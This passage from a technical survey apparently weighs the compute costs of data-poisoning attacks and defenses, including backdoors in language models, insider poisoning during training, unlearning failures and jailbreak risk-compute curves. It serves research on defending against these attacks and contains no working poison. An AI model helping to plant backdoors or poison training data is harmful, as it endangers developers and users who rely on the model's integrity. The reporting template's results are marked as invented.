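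They tested this on 191,939 news headlines from 2012 to 2017, which the classifiers had to sort into 41 categories. Each month's headlines served as a test for classifiers trained only on earlier months. The defense provably protected a sizable share of the predictions against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or that lasted up to 6 to 9 months. It lost little accuracy, though an ordinary classifier got only 54% of the headlines right.

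The guarantee holds no matter how many headlines the attacker adds or how much compute it uses to make them. A criminal group with a large compute budget but only three months can't use that compute to change the predictions the guarantee covers. An intelligence agency that can wait two years can poison the data for all 24 classifiers. All the classifiers were built on the same pretrained language model, and the guarantee doesn't cover poison in that model's training data. Nobody has shown that the method works for training a large language model, where splitting the data by month would leave far less data for the model trained on each part.

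### When the last move doesn't help

A developer who doesn't suspect poisoning may never use the last move. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the poisoned and clean models scored within a point on standard tests, averaging 58.5% and 58.3% at the largest size. On ordinary requests without a trigger, the poisoned models almost never issued the harmful command. These results would give a developer no reason to look for poison. Developers need a suspicion to start a special investigation, but not to run a routine filter on all their data.

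The advantage also disappears if the defense is public and never changes. A developer who announces a filter and uses it with the same settings for years has in effect moved first, because the attacker can rehearse against that exact filter. This brings $t$ closer to 1 and leaves the compute for rehearsals as the main obstacle. EPIC and Friendly Noise are both public, so a developer who used either with its published settings would be in this position.

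Going back to older data works for faces, but some models need recent data. In Wang and Feizi's experiment, a classifier trained on only the latest month sorted 59% of world news headlines correctly, while one trained on the latest twelve months sorted 26% correctly because the older stories were misleading. For travel headlines, the one-month classifier got 52% right and the twelve-month classifier got 62%. A developer of a travel model could therefore leave out a suspicious month with little loss of accuracy, while a developer of a news model might have to choose between possible poison and an out-of-date model.

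An insider who can see the model during training may get more than one attempt at poisoning it. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note from an organization that studies the risks of advanced AI, considers an insider who obtains the half-trained model and uses it to craft innocent-looking data for the rest of the run. This attacker can tune the poison on the victim's own model instead of a surrogate. If the first batch doesn't work, there may be time to insert another, which takes far less compute than repeatedly rehearsing the attack from scratch. The note suggests that companies be especially careful with data created during a run and add it only after tracing and vetting its source.

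### Keeping the defense secret

Forethought also proposes ways to strengthen the defender's position. It wants researchers to stage contests in which one team poisons a model and another tries to detect the poisoning. The defenders first freeze their methods. The attackers then get increasing advantages, such as more poison, repeated tries against the frozen methods, and access to the model during training. Once the attackers succeed, the defenders may respond. If the defenders still can't win reliably, the organizers can let them "move last" with a lot of compute, or stop the attackers from testing against their methods. A real company would do the latter by restricting who knows the details of its data filters and its audits of the finished model.

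The note calls itself rough and reports no experiments, so it is unclear how much these measures would help. The secrecy also conflicts with a rule in security engineering, which Steinhardt and colleagues followed, that a defense may rely on a secret key but not on a secret method. Outside researchers can't test a secret filter, the employees who run it know how it works, and an attacker may be able to bribe one of them.

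Secrecy is more useful here than in most of computer security because the attacker has to plant the poison before training. An encryption key has to stay secret for as long as the message matters, but a poisoning defense only has to stay secret until the developer has finished collecting the data, since an attacker who learns about it afterwards can't change the poison. The developer could then publish the filter for others to examine and use a different one for the next model. This approach would not stop an insider who can still add data after collection closes.

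Developers could also publish the method and keep only its settings secret, as the key, choosing them at random once the data is in. This protects the model only if poison prepared for one setting tends to fail under the others. Random noise like that in Friendly Noise may not meet this condition, since the poison only has to work on average across the random draws. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues raise the same idea for the poisoner. A photo tool could alter each user's pictures in a secret random way, so that a company couldn't learn to resist it by training on other people's altered pictures. Existing tools don't do this, and they call it an open problem.

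A laboratory could measure how much it helps to keep a filter's settings secret by crafting poison against nine settings and testing it on a tenth. If the poison works nearly as well on the tenth, secrecy adds almost nothing. If it fails, the developer gets a lower $t$ for as long as the setting stays secret. Either way, the laboratory should estimate the compute needed to break the defense from a test in which the attacker knows the setting, since a real attacker could learn it by bribing an employee.

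## What the defense and the cleanup cost the defender

A defense that adds $1 million to the cost of an attack is a bargain if the developer pays $1,000 for it, and a poor deal at $10 million. The defense may slow every training run and may make the model less accurate, and if poison gets through anyway, the developer also has to pay to remove it.

Slower training is the easiest cost to measure. EPIC multiplied training time by about 1.4, and the defense of Geiping and colleagues multiplied it by about 16. For a model that costs $100 million to train, EPIC would add $40 million and the other defense $1.5 billion. The developer pays this whether or not anyone attacks. The experiments before the final run may also need the defense, because settings that suit an undefended model may not suit a defended one. Final runs use only a minority of a large AI company's research compute, so the full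 overhead could be several times that of the final run alone.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

The monthly vote on news headlines belongs to a family of defenses that add little or no training compute and come with a proof. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into $k$ slices, trains a separate model on each, and has the models vote on every input. A hash function, a fixed rule for turning an example into a number, assigns each example to a slice. The number depends only on the example itself, so adding one picture changes only one slice.

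If label $c$ wins the vote with $n_c$ votes, the attacker can't change the result by adding or removing up to

$$\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \ne c}\,(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}[c' < c])}{2} \right\rfloor$$

training examples. The term $\mathbb{1}[c' < c]$ is 1 if the rival label $c'$ would win a tie and 0 otherwise. Suppose 31 of 50 models vote for "ship" and 12 for "truck". Each poison can turn at most one vote, which narrows the gap by two. Nine poisons leave "ship" ahead by 22 to 21, and a tenth could reverse the result. Altering an existing picture counts as two changes, since it removes one example and adds another.

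The attacker's compute does not appear in the formula because the proof assumes the attacker completely controls any model whose slice contains a poison. Someone with ten thousand victim-scale runs could search for the perfect poison, but that poison would still change only one vote. The guarantee does not cover more than nine poisons. The defense may still work against more, but how much compute it takes to break is again an open question.

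These are Levine and Feizi's results. The fourth column gives the number of added or removed examples at which half of the test pictures are still both correctly labeled and provably safe.

| Dataset | Slices | Accuracy | Changes tolerated | Total training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 | 6.6 hours |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 | 13.5 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 | 1.2 hours |
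| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 | 2.4 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.5% | none | 5 hours |

A model can learn to recognize handwritten digits from a few dozen examples, and the guarantee there is strong. On CIFAR-10, nine poisoned examples are 0.018% of the training set, while the attacks that EPIC and Friendly Noise were built to stop poison about 1%. The developer also loses at least 20 points of accuracy compared with an ordinary network.

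Most of that loss comes from training each model on so little data. If the attacker can only change labels, every model can safely learn from all the pictures without their labels and use only the labels in its own slice. With 1,000 slices, this version got 89.0% of CIFAR-10 right and tolerated 392 wrong labels. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) continues this work by using the networks' inner workings to calculate the most damage that wrong labels can do to such an ensemble.

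*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets larger guarantees against general poisoning by using each example in several of the voting models, so the defender must train on it several times. There may not be much more to gain, because if the unproven conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, voting comes within a constant factor of the best robustness any defense could achieve, provided that the voting models learn from as few examples as possible.

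### What voting costs on a larger dataset

Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested the method on 1.28 million ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. Because each of the $k$ voting networks has less data to learn from, Wang and Feizi divided the width of its layers by $\sqrt{k}$. The compute a network needs grows roughly with the square of its width, so the $k$ narrow networks together should need about as much compute to run as one wide network.

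| Voting models | Total training time | Time to classify 50,000 pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 hours | 15 seconds | 52.5% |
| 3 | 3.7 hours | 29 seconds | 35.9% |
| 16 | 2.9 hours | 119 seconds | 18.3% |

With 16 voters, training took little more than half as long as for the single network, so the slowdown factor $d$ was about 0.55. But using the model took eight times as long, or about six times with larger batches of pictures, because narrower layers stopped saving time. Accuracy fell by two thirds. The developer gets a guarantee against at most eight poisons, and only for pictures on which all the voters agree.

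Sorting pictures into 1,000 classes is a hard test. When Wang and Feizi counted a prediction as correct if the right label was among the top 100 guesses, accuracy fell only from 97% to 83%. They suggest estimating how many slices a developer can use by dividing the size of the dataset by the number of examples needed to learn the task well. A company with a hundred times the data it needs could have about a hundred voters.

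Their experiments also help estimate how much compute it takes to make up for lost accuracy. Doubling the width of the single network raised its accuracy from 52.5% to 53.5% and its training time from 5.3 hours to 12.8. The extra point therefore took 1.4 extra training runs, more than the one extra run that the defense requires in the invented example. A developer who reports a defense's training time but ignores a one-point loss in accuracy may be leaving out more compute than the defense adds to training.

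### Voting on text

Language models are harder to protect by voting, because each word a model writes affects all the words after it. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) therefore also calculates how many poisons an attacker would need to make the model produce one specific harmful word or phrase. This is a weaker guarantee than certifying that the answer stays unchanged.

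Suppose 30 of 50 models vote for one word, 20 for another and none for a harmful third. Five poisons could produce a tie between the first two. Getting the third word chosen would take at least 17, because the attacker has to take votes from both of the others. Ghitu and Wicker certified an AI agent's calls to outside software against attackers who modify up to 0.5% of the training data. In ordinary backdoor tests, voting cut the attack's success rate from 40–48% to below 6%.

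Training again took little extra compute, but every answer now requires running all the voting models. For a popular chatbot, that could take far more compute than a second training run. Fine-tuning only part of each model reduced the delay but weakened the guarantee.

### Clipping gradients and adding noise

A developer can keep a single model and limit how far any one example can push it. The usual method shortens each example's gradient $g_i$ to a maximum length $R$ and adds random noise:

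$$\tilde{g} = \frac{1}{B} \left( \sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{R}{\|g_i\|}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 R^2 I) \right)$$

Here $B$ is the number of examples in a training step and $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested this in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) because poisons tend to have longer gradients than clean examples.

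On CIFAR-10, an attack with a single poison succeeded half the time against an undefended model. Clipping alone lowered that to 21%, but the model lost 48% of its accuracy, so a model that had been right 80% of the time would be right about 42%. With a moderate amount of noise, the attack succeeded about as often and the loss of accuracy was only 15%. On an easier set of clothing pictures, clipping cut the success rate to about 1%, with a 4% loss of accuracy.

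An attacker can get around clipping by using more poisons, because small updates in the same direction add up. Hong and colleagues found that strict clipping on shopping records raised the average number of poisons needed from 1.1 to 5.4, but the attack still succeeded over 94% of the time. Stopping it took so much noise that the models lost 61% to 75% of their accuracy. These results give little evidence about an attacker who adapts, and gradient matching later defeated this kind of training.

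### Getting the poison out

If a developer finds poison in the training data, the safe remedy is to delete it and train again from new random weights. The new model trains only on the remaining data, so it can't retain anything from the deleted examples. For the $100 million model, this costs another $100 million, or $200 million if the defense doubles the price of a run.

Retraining is safe only if the developer found all the poison. As Schoepf and Foster (2024) explain in *Potion*, any poison left in the data plants the backdoor again. In *Hidden Poison*, Di, Douglas and colleagues (2023) describe an attack that uses deletion. The attacker adds poison along with other examples that cancel its effect, then asks the developer to delete those other examples. Retraining on the remaining data activates the poison.

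*Machine unlearning* is meant to remove the influence of chosen examples with much less compute than retraining. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight unlearning methods on an image classifier and on GPT-2, a small language model, with 1.5% to 2.5% of the data poisoned. The conditions were as favorable as a defender could expect, since each method was given a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to 10% of the compute used for the original training.

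None of the methods matched retraining on every attack. The simplest method continues training the model on only the clean data. When the poison was meant to lower overall accuracy, this method raised accuracy from 69.6% to 86.7% in the worst case, compared with 89.2% after retraining. But it usually failed to remove a targeted attack, even though the model's accuracy looked normal.

A common test for unlearning uses a model's error on an example to infer whether the model trained on it. Most of the unlearning methods did well on this test. Pawelczyk and colleagues then added harmless random noise to some training pictures and checked whether the model's gradients still reflected that exact noise after unlearning. The gradients still did, so the methods had left traces that the common test missed.

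Further training on clean data may fail to undo poisoning for two reasons. First, poison moves a model's parameters much further than the same number of ordinary examples would, so undoing the change takes more steps than the compute budget allows. Second, it moves them in a direction nearly perpendicular to the one clean data moves them in, so more training on clean data does little to reverse the change. The evidence for both comes from simple linear models, and deep networks may differ.

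Later work has reached broadly similar results. *MUBox* (2025), a test suite for unlearning, also assumed that the developer had identified the poisoned data, and found that success varied widely with the type and setting of the attack. One method it tested preserved accuracy with 2,500 poisoned examples but not with 5,000. For the harder case where the developer has found only some of the poisoned data, Schoepf and Foster reduced the average accuracy lost to unlearning from 5.68% to 1.41%. However, a developer who doesn't know the trigger has trouble checking whether the backdoor is gone.

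Developers whose models are trained on separate slices of the data and then vote can safely remove poisons with less retraining. Each poison affects only one slice, so deleting nine poisons means retraining at most nine of 50 models. This saving disappears when there are many poisons. If 250 poisoned documents fall at random into 50 slices, they will probably reach at least 49 of them.

### Poison that makes removal expensive

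An attacker may only want to run up the developer's bill, regardless of what the model does. *Hard to Forget* (Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld, 2022) attacks a method that removes examples from linear models and certifies that the resulting model is nearly indistinguishable from one retrained without them. The method handles each deletion with an update about a thousand times faster than full retraining, but it keeps a running bound on the accumulated error and retrains from scratch when that bound gets too high.

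The attacker submits training examples whose removal will add as much as possible to the bound, and later asks for their deletion, as privacy law may allow. In a test on telling handwritten 3s from 8s, the attack cut the number of deletions the developer could process between retrains from 132 to about 8. Over 500 deletions, the developer would retrain about 61 times instead of four. The model's accuracy did not change, so the developer would get no warning. On three other datasets, the number of deletions between retrains fell by 67% to 79%.

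Preparing the poison took about nine seconds with a fast approximation, and the attack worked about as well when the attacker had only data similar to the developer's. So far, the attack applies only to linear models, which take little compute to retrain. Marchant and colleagues knew of no certified removal method for deep networks, where each forced retraining would take far more compute.

### The exchange ratio

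To compare the two sides' costs, divide the extra cost a defense imposes on attackers by the extra cost it imposes on defenders:

$$E = \frac{\text{extra cost to attackers}}{\text{extra cost to defenders}}$$

The *exchange ratio* is the compute a defense adds to the attack divided by the compute it adds to the developer's training. In the invented example, the defense doubles the compute needed for training, so the developer uses the equivalent of one extra run. The attack goes from 1,200 runs to 2,400, which gives a ratio of 1,200. The more efficient attack goes from 1.2 runs to 2.4, which gives a ratio of only 1.2.

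One set of poisoned web pages may also work against several developers. If five developers use the defense, they pay for five extra runs in total, while the attacker still prepares the poison once. The ratio drops to $1.2 / 5 = 0.24$, so the developers together pay more than four dollars for every dollar they add to the attacker's costs.

With $n$ developers, and with $s$ for the size of each rehearsal as a share of a full run, the general form is

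$$E = \frac{T \times M \times a \times s \times (d - 1)}{n \times (d - 1)} = \frac{T \times M \times a \times s}{n}$$

The slowdown $d$ cancels out, so a defense that only slows training has the same ratio whether it doubles the compute needed or multiplies it by 16. To raise the ratio, a defense has to make the attacker use more updates, more surrogates or larger ones. If it forced the efficient attack back up from 5 updates to 50, the attack would take as much compute as 24 runs, compared with 1.2 without the defense, and the ratio for a single developer would be 22.8.

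The five developers could also each use a different defense. If the attacker had to rehearse against each of them, the efficient attack would take 12 runs, and the ratio would rise from 0.24 to about 2.2. If the defense is a filter and the developers share a dataset, one of them can run it once for all five, but an attacker who gets past that filter gets past it for all five.

The formula compares the same optimized attack with and without the defense, which can understate the benefit. If an attacker could have corrupted the undefended model with 250 simple documents and no rehearsals, the benefit of blocking those documents includes all 2.4 runs of the efficient attack. The formula can also overstate the benefit, because the attacker may have another way to corrupt the model. In the earlier example where bribing an employee costs $5 million, the defense adds at most $5 million to the attacker's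 cost. If the defense costs the developer $100 million, the ratio is at most 0.05.

The ratio also depends on how often attacks occur, because the developer spends compute on the defense in every run and the attacker spends it only when attacking. If attackers target one run in ten, a ratio of 1.2 falls to 0.12.

A defense can be worth buying even when the ratio is below 1, because its value depends on the losses it prevents. If a $100 million defense lowers the chance of a $1 billion loss by 20 percentage points, it saves $200 million on average and is worth buying at any ratio. But a low ratio means a determined attacker can keep up as the defender spends more.

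### Who pays for retraining

An attacker spends almost nothing to plant 250 documents, while a developer who finds them in the $100 million model and retrains with the defense spends $200 million. If the developer does this after every attack, a group that only wants to hurt the company doesn't need to hide its backdoor. It could plant a crude one, announce it, and do the same after the next release.

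The developer can often avoid paying for a full training run. If the poison was in the fine-tuning data, repeating the fine-tuning is enough and may cost only a few hundred dollars. If all the poison came late in pretraining, the developer can retrain from a copy of the model saved before then. If the first poisoned document appeared 80% of the way through, this takes about a fifth of a run. Using a saved copy doesn't help if the poison is spread evenly through the data, since the first of 250 randomly placed documents appears, on average, less than half a percent of the way in.

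Retraining also costs less if the developer was about to train a new model anyway. If a spam filter's owner rebuilds it from scratch every night, the owner only needs to clean the dataset before the next rebuild. Suppose the $100 million model is meant to last twelve months and the developer finds poison in the ninth. Replacing it immediately gives up three months of use, worth about $25 million if the model's value is spread evenly over the year. Waiting for the scheduled replacement adds no compute cost, but customers keep using a poisoned model for three more months. If the developer finds the poison in the first month, replacing the model costs almost the full price of a run.

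Routine retraining has this advantage only if the new model starts from fresh weights. Updating the old model is cheaper each time, but a backdoor can survive the updates, so developers who find poisoned data may still have to pay for a full training run.

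## How to state a compute budget in a poisoning threat model

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando et al., 2024) describes its attacker precisely in most respects. The attacker can add text amounting to 0.1% of the pretraining data, and this text ends up at random places in the data. The attacker doesn't know the model's architecture and has no control over later training. To show that 0.1% is realistic, the paper cites an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia. Wikipedia makes up 4.3% of the pretraining dataset used, so tampering with it alone would be enough.

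They don't state how much compute the attacker has. Their poison consists of chats that follow simple templates, with four kinds of misbehavior as the goal. Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect after the training that turns a model into a chatbot. One of them, which makes the model produce gibberish after a trigger, still worked when the poison was only 0.001% of the data. Writing such poison takes almost no compute, so these successes are within reach of anyone who can place the documents. But without a compute budget, a reader can't draw several other conclusions:

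- Whether the fourth attack fails in general. It used a trigger that was supposed to make the chatbot answer harmful requests, and safety training overwrote it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models had too little training to learn the behavior. An attacker who could rehearse might also have found documents that work better.
- Whether 0.001% is close to the minimum. As Muhamed and colleagues found, a lot depends on which examples the attacker poisons, so one who tests many choices might need less poison.
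- Whether filtering would help. Zhang and colleagues find it plausible that a dedicated attacker could get around a fixed list of filters. That could take an afternoon or a thousand training runs.

Other threat models also leave out compute. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. In slides on the subject, Vassilev lists the capabilities as control over the training set, the model or the source code, and access to query the model. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) identifies fair computational budgets as one of three things that tests of adversarial robustness have often failed to standardize.

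Omitting the compute budget does no harm if the defender has a proof. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) assumes an attacker who knows the data, the architecture and even the model's parameters at every training step, and limits only the number of changed samples. An exact certificate covers the worst possible choice of those samples, however much compute an attacker would need to find it.

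### Runs, operations, chip-hours and dollars

The invented attack takes 2,400 victim-scale runs. The small language model from the earlier examples takes $8.4 \times 10^{22}$ operations to train. Here is the compute the attack needs against that model, in four units.

| Unit | Today | Chips twice as fast, same hourly price | Hourly price halves | Victim takes ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
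| Victim-scale runs | 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Operations | $2 \times 10^{26}$ | $2 \times 10^{26}$ | $2 \times 10^{26}$ | $2 \times 10^{27}$ |
| Chip-hours | 226 million | 113 million | 226 million | 2.3 billion |
| Dollars | $450 million | $225 million | $225 million | $4.5 billion |

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Risk Under Pressure* for measuring an attacker's compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs). They study jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to ignore its safeguards. An attack's running time can vary by orders of magnitude with the chip and the software, while the number of operations stays the same. Anyone who knows the hardware and the contract can convert operations into hours, energy or dollars. They acknowledge that the count ignores practical limits such as memory speed and how much of the work can run in parallel.

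A count of operations doesn't show how hard the attack is relative to training the victim. An attack that takes $10^{23}$ operations is equivalent to about one training run of the small language model, but tens of thousands of runs of a $10 image classifier. Counting in training runs does show this, and the count can carry over from a small victim to a large one if the attack needs the same number of updates and surrogates for both. (The first row of the table assumes this, but nobody has shown it for a strong defense.) However, the number of runs doesn't show who could afford them.

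A threat model should state how many training runs at the victim's scale the attacker can perform and how many operations one such run takes. Readers can then multiply the two and estimate the cost at current chip prices. A dollar figure is also useful because an attacker compares the price with the expected gain, but it needs a date and an hourly rate.

A threat model should also specify which operations its compute budget includes. Zhang and colleagues estimate that their experiments used about 175 zettaFLOPs, or $1.75 \times 10^{23}$ operations, with the chips at 35% utilization. They trained models of five sizes in seven poisoning settings. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, those 35 runs come to about 61 zettaFLOPs, and dividing 61 by 0.35 gives about 175. The estimate therefore seems to count the operations the chips could have performed in that time, which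 is almost three times the number they did perform.

A dollar figure can also cover something other than compute. According to the survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), an attacker can poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned pictures, for about $60. That pays for getting the poison into the dataset. Optimizing the pictures first, if the attack required it, would cost extra.

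### Risk-compute curves

An attack's success rate at one budget is little guide to its success rate at others, so *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) plotted the success of attacks on image classifiers against the number of iterations or queries. Ehghaghi and colleagues plot jailbreak success against compute instead, because one query can take far more compute than another.

In their tests, an attacker gets up to ten queries to make a model comply with a harmful request. After each query, a second model judges whether the answer is harmful, and the attacker stops at the first success. Let $\hat{R}(\lambda)$ be the share of trials that succeed within $\lambda$ queries, and $\bar{C}(\lambda)$ the average number of operations per trial within those queries. The *risk-compute curve* plots $\hat{R}$ against $\bar{C}$ as $\lambda$ grows.

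They summarize each curve with two numbers. The first is the compute needed to reach 50% success:

$$C_{@0.5} = \min_{\lambda} \left\{ \bar{C}(\lambda) : \hat{R}(\lambda) \ge 0.5 \right\}$$

The second is the *average efficiency*, which they define as the area under the curve divided by the largest amount of compute:

$$AE = \frac{1}{\bar{C}_{max}} \int \hat{R} \; d\bar{C}$$

As written, this is the average height of the curve, a number between 0 and 1. The published values are per trillion operations, so the researchers seem to have divided by compute a second time. In that form, a high value means the attacker gets a lot of success per unit of compute.

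Two attacks with the same success rate can require very different amounts of compute. Against the base version of Tulu 3, an openly available language model with 8 billion parameters, a template attack and GCG both succeeded in 100% of trials. The template attack wraps the request in a ready-made template, such as a role-play. GCG appends a string of nonsense and improves it step by step, testing 128 candidate changes each time. The template attack reached 50% success after 9.2 trillion operations, and GCG after 59.3 trillion, which is 6.4 times as many. Their average efficiencies were 0.053 and 0.008 per trillion operations, respectively.

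Ehghaghi and colleagues report the compute needed as infinite when an attack doesn't reach a 50% success rate within ten queries. They did this for GCG against a fine-tuned version of Tulu 3, where it succeeded in 31% of trials. The test shows only that GCG needs more than ten queries to reach 50%, so it would be more accurate to report the compute as greater than the largest budget tested.

### Curves for an attacker with one real try

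A data center chip can perform 59.3 trillion operations in about a quarter of a second, so a point on a jailbreak curve is cheap. For poisoning, the researcher has to run the whole attack and then train victims on the result. Suppose a researcher prepares $m$ separate poisons with a compute budget of $B$ runs each, and trains $n$ victims on each poison. The estimated success rate is

$$\hat{R}(B) = \frac{1}{m\,n} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{victim } j \text{ trained on poison } i \text{ misbehaves}\right]$$

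With a defense that slows training by a factor $d$, one point on the curve takes $m \times (B + n \times d)$ runs. For ten poisons ($m = 10$), three victims per poison ($n = 3$), $d = 2$ and the invented attack's 2,400 runs ($B = 2400$), the total is 24,060 runs, or about $240,000 for a classifier that costs $10 to train. Testing a single poison would cost much less, but that poison might be unusually good or bad.

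Success also has to be defined differently for a poisoner than for a jailbreaker, who sees every answer and fails only if all ten queries fail. A poisoner with one real try must commit to the poison before seeing any result. If a poison works on 20% of victims, this poisoner's chance of success is 20%, while the chance that the poison works on at least one of ten independent victims is $1 - 0.8^{10} = 89\%$. A researcher who trains ten victims and reports the best one is therefore describing an attacker with ten independent real tries.

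For the same reason, the horizontal axis should show all the compute the attacker uses before the real attempt. Ehghaghi and colleagues can average over attackers who stop early, but a poisoner can stop early only based on a rehearsal, which may be wrong. The victim models in the test should also differ from the surrogates, at least in their random starting weights.

The summary numbers need changes too. Fifty percent is a high threshold when a criminal group may be willing to pay for a 30% chance of success, so a developer will want to know the compute needed to reach 10%. The average efficiency is less useful because budgets up to 240 runs cover only the first tenth of an axis that extends to 2,400, so the average mostly reflects attackers with the largest budgets. With only three or four points within an attacker's budget, it is simpler to list them all.

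Muhamed and colleagues already come close to this. They state separate budgets for poisoned examples and for complete fine-tune-and-evaluate runs, and on their smallest model they plot success against the number of runs. With ten runs, for instance, an existing scoring method reached 36% success.

### What to count

*AdversariaLLM* (2025) is a toolbox for testing jailbreaks that records queries, elapsed time and operations. It separates the resources for finding an attack from those for using it. A single total would hide how differently attacks divide their resources between the two. GCG uses a lot of compute to find a good string, which then takes little compute to use. Best-of-N does the opposite, making small random changes to a prompt and sampling a great many answers until one is harmful.

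The cost of using a poisoning attack comes mostly from posting the pages and later typing the trigger, and may be less than $100. A reader who looks only at this figure will think that every poisoning attack is nearly free. Separating the cost of use from the cost of the search can also wrongly suggest that the attacker searches only once. A jailbreaker can reuse a good prompt on the same model many times, but a poisoner whose next victim has a new filter may have to repeat most of the search.

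Victim models that a researcher trains to measure an attack's success belong in neither category, since a real attacker doesn't have to train them. All 175 zettaFLOPs in Zhang and colleagues' estimate went into such experiments. Counting them as part of the attack would make a poison built from a few templates look like one of the most compute-intensive ever made. But any full-scale runs the attacker needs to choose among finished poisons are part of the search.

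By contrast, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, set no limit on computation on the attacker's own machines. They consider attackers who copy a company's model by training their own on its answers, and they limit the number of queries and distinct prompts. They reason that the company controls access to its model, while local compute depends only on the attacker's resources.

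Libon and colleagues tested a defense that changes the model's choice of words so that its answers are less useful for training. The original evaluation allowed one query for each of 5,231 prompts, and a copy trained on the answers lost about 40% of its accuracy. Libon and colleagues recovered much of that loss by deleting repeated passages from the answers, which required no extra queries. With two queries per prompt, the copy was almost as accurate as without the defense at the defense's three mildest settings. Whether the defense seemed to work depended on the number of queries allowed, which earlier evaluations had tied to the size of the dataset for no particular reason.

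If poisoning researchers assumed that attackers have unlimited local compute, they would have to call a defense broken whether the attack took 30 runs or 30 billion. Defenses that only increase the compute an attack needs would then have no value by definition. The assumption is reasonable where compute doesn't limit the attacker, for instance when the victim is a classifier that costs $10 to train. It also suits the voting defenses, whose guarantees hold at any compute budget.

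The quantities Libon and colleagues count correspond, in poisoning, to the number of poisoned examples and the number of real tries. A poisoner can't get more of either just by renting more chips, so the threat model needs a separate limit on each.

### A reporting template

The table below fills in a template for the invented example, with the $10 image classifier as the victim. One run takes about five chip-hours, or $4.5 \times 10^{18}$ operations. The developer wants to claim that the defense holds against attackers with enough compute for up to 240 runs. All the test results are made up.

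| What to report | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Actor and access | Criminal group that can post pictures the developer will collect, and knows the defense and its settings |
| Goal and poison budget | One chosen picture gets a wrong label; 1% of the training pictures |
| Total compute | Claim covers 240 runs ($1.1 \times 10^{21}$ operations); tests go up to 2,400 runs ($1.1 \times 10^{22}$) |
| Largest single run | 6 runs' worth of compute, for one defended surrogate and its derivative |
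| Surrogate size | Same as the victim, trained with the same defense |
| Included in the total | The search for one poison |
| Reported separately | 5,000 runs on abandoned versions of the attack; 180 runs to train victims for testing |
| Real tries and deadline | One try; the poison must be online within 12 months |
| Success at 24 runs | 1 of 30 victims |
| Success at 240 runs | 2 of 30 victims |
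| Success at 2,400 runs | 17 of 30 victims |
| Defender's overhead | One extra run per training; accuracy falls from 94% to 92%; no extra cost in use |

The largest single run matters because some attackers, such as an insider at a large AI company, can do many small runs but can't hide or assemble the chips for a large one. The deadline matters because the updates have to happen in sequence. With one chip per surrogate, each update in the example takes about 30 hours, so 50 updates take two months. An attack with 500 updates would take 20 months and miss the deadline unless the attacker split each surrogate across several chips.

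Even a careful paper can easily misstate the size of the surrogate model. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested whether a jailbreak tuned on a surrogate works on a target with 8 billion parameters. They name a surrogate with 8 billion parameters when they describe the setup, but one with half a billion when they report the results. A reader can't tell whether the attacker needed a model as large as the target or one a sixteenth its size.

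Testing at ten times the claimed budget shows whether the defense fails just above that budget. *RobustBlack* (2024) similarly quadrupled the budgets of its best attacks on image classifiers to see whether a defended model had held out only because the budgets were small. In the invented example, a developer who stopped at 240 runs would have seen two successes in 30 and missed that 2,400 runs beat the defense more than half the time. Even a factor of ten may be too small, since Muhamed and colleagues' scorer cut the number of runs by more than that.

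The three budgets also require different attacks. One update on eight surrogates takes 48 runs, so an attacker with 24 runs has to use four updates on a single surrogate instead. A researcher who tests only shortened versions of the attack that uses the most compute will underestimate what attackers with smaller budgets can do.

*SCOUT* (2025) is a good example of how to report the defender's overhead. The defense trains a small extra model to score the words in fine-tuning data, then discards it. This adds 19% to 32% to ordinary training time, with an average of 24%, and the finished model takes no longer to run. Reporting the attacker's compute alongside the defender's overhead lets readers work out the exchange ratio.

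Libon and colleagues recommend setting the budget by comparing what an attacker could realistically afford with the cost of the attacker's next-best option. If a company's model costs $100 million to train and its employees would take a $5 million bribe, the relevant budget is 0.05 of a training run. If the company has raised the cost of every other route of attack to $500 million, the budget is five runs. Results for the defense at 0.05, 5 and 50 runs are more useful to such a company than results at 2,400.

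Tests at these ratios are affordable on the $10 classifier, where 50 runs cost $500 per poison. But 0.05 of a classifier run buys only 50 cents' worth of surrogate training, perhaps too little for the surrogate to learn anything. The same fraction of the large model's run is $5 million, which pays for a capable model. An attack that fails at this ratio on the classifier may therefore still work on the large model.

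### "Not broken by attacks costing up to X"

Carlini and colleagues point out that a scientific claim has to be falsifiable, meaning that some experiment could contradict it. "Robust to data poisoning" fails this test if nobody knows which attackers it covers. The developer in the example could write instead:

> Our adaptive gradient attack did not break the defense with up to 240 victim-scale runs of $4.5 \times 10^{18}$ operations each, succeeding on 2 of 30 victims. It broke the defense with 2,400 runs, succeeding on 17 of 30.

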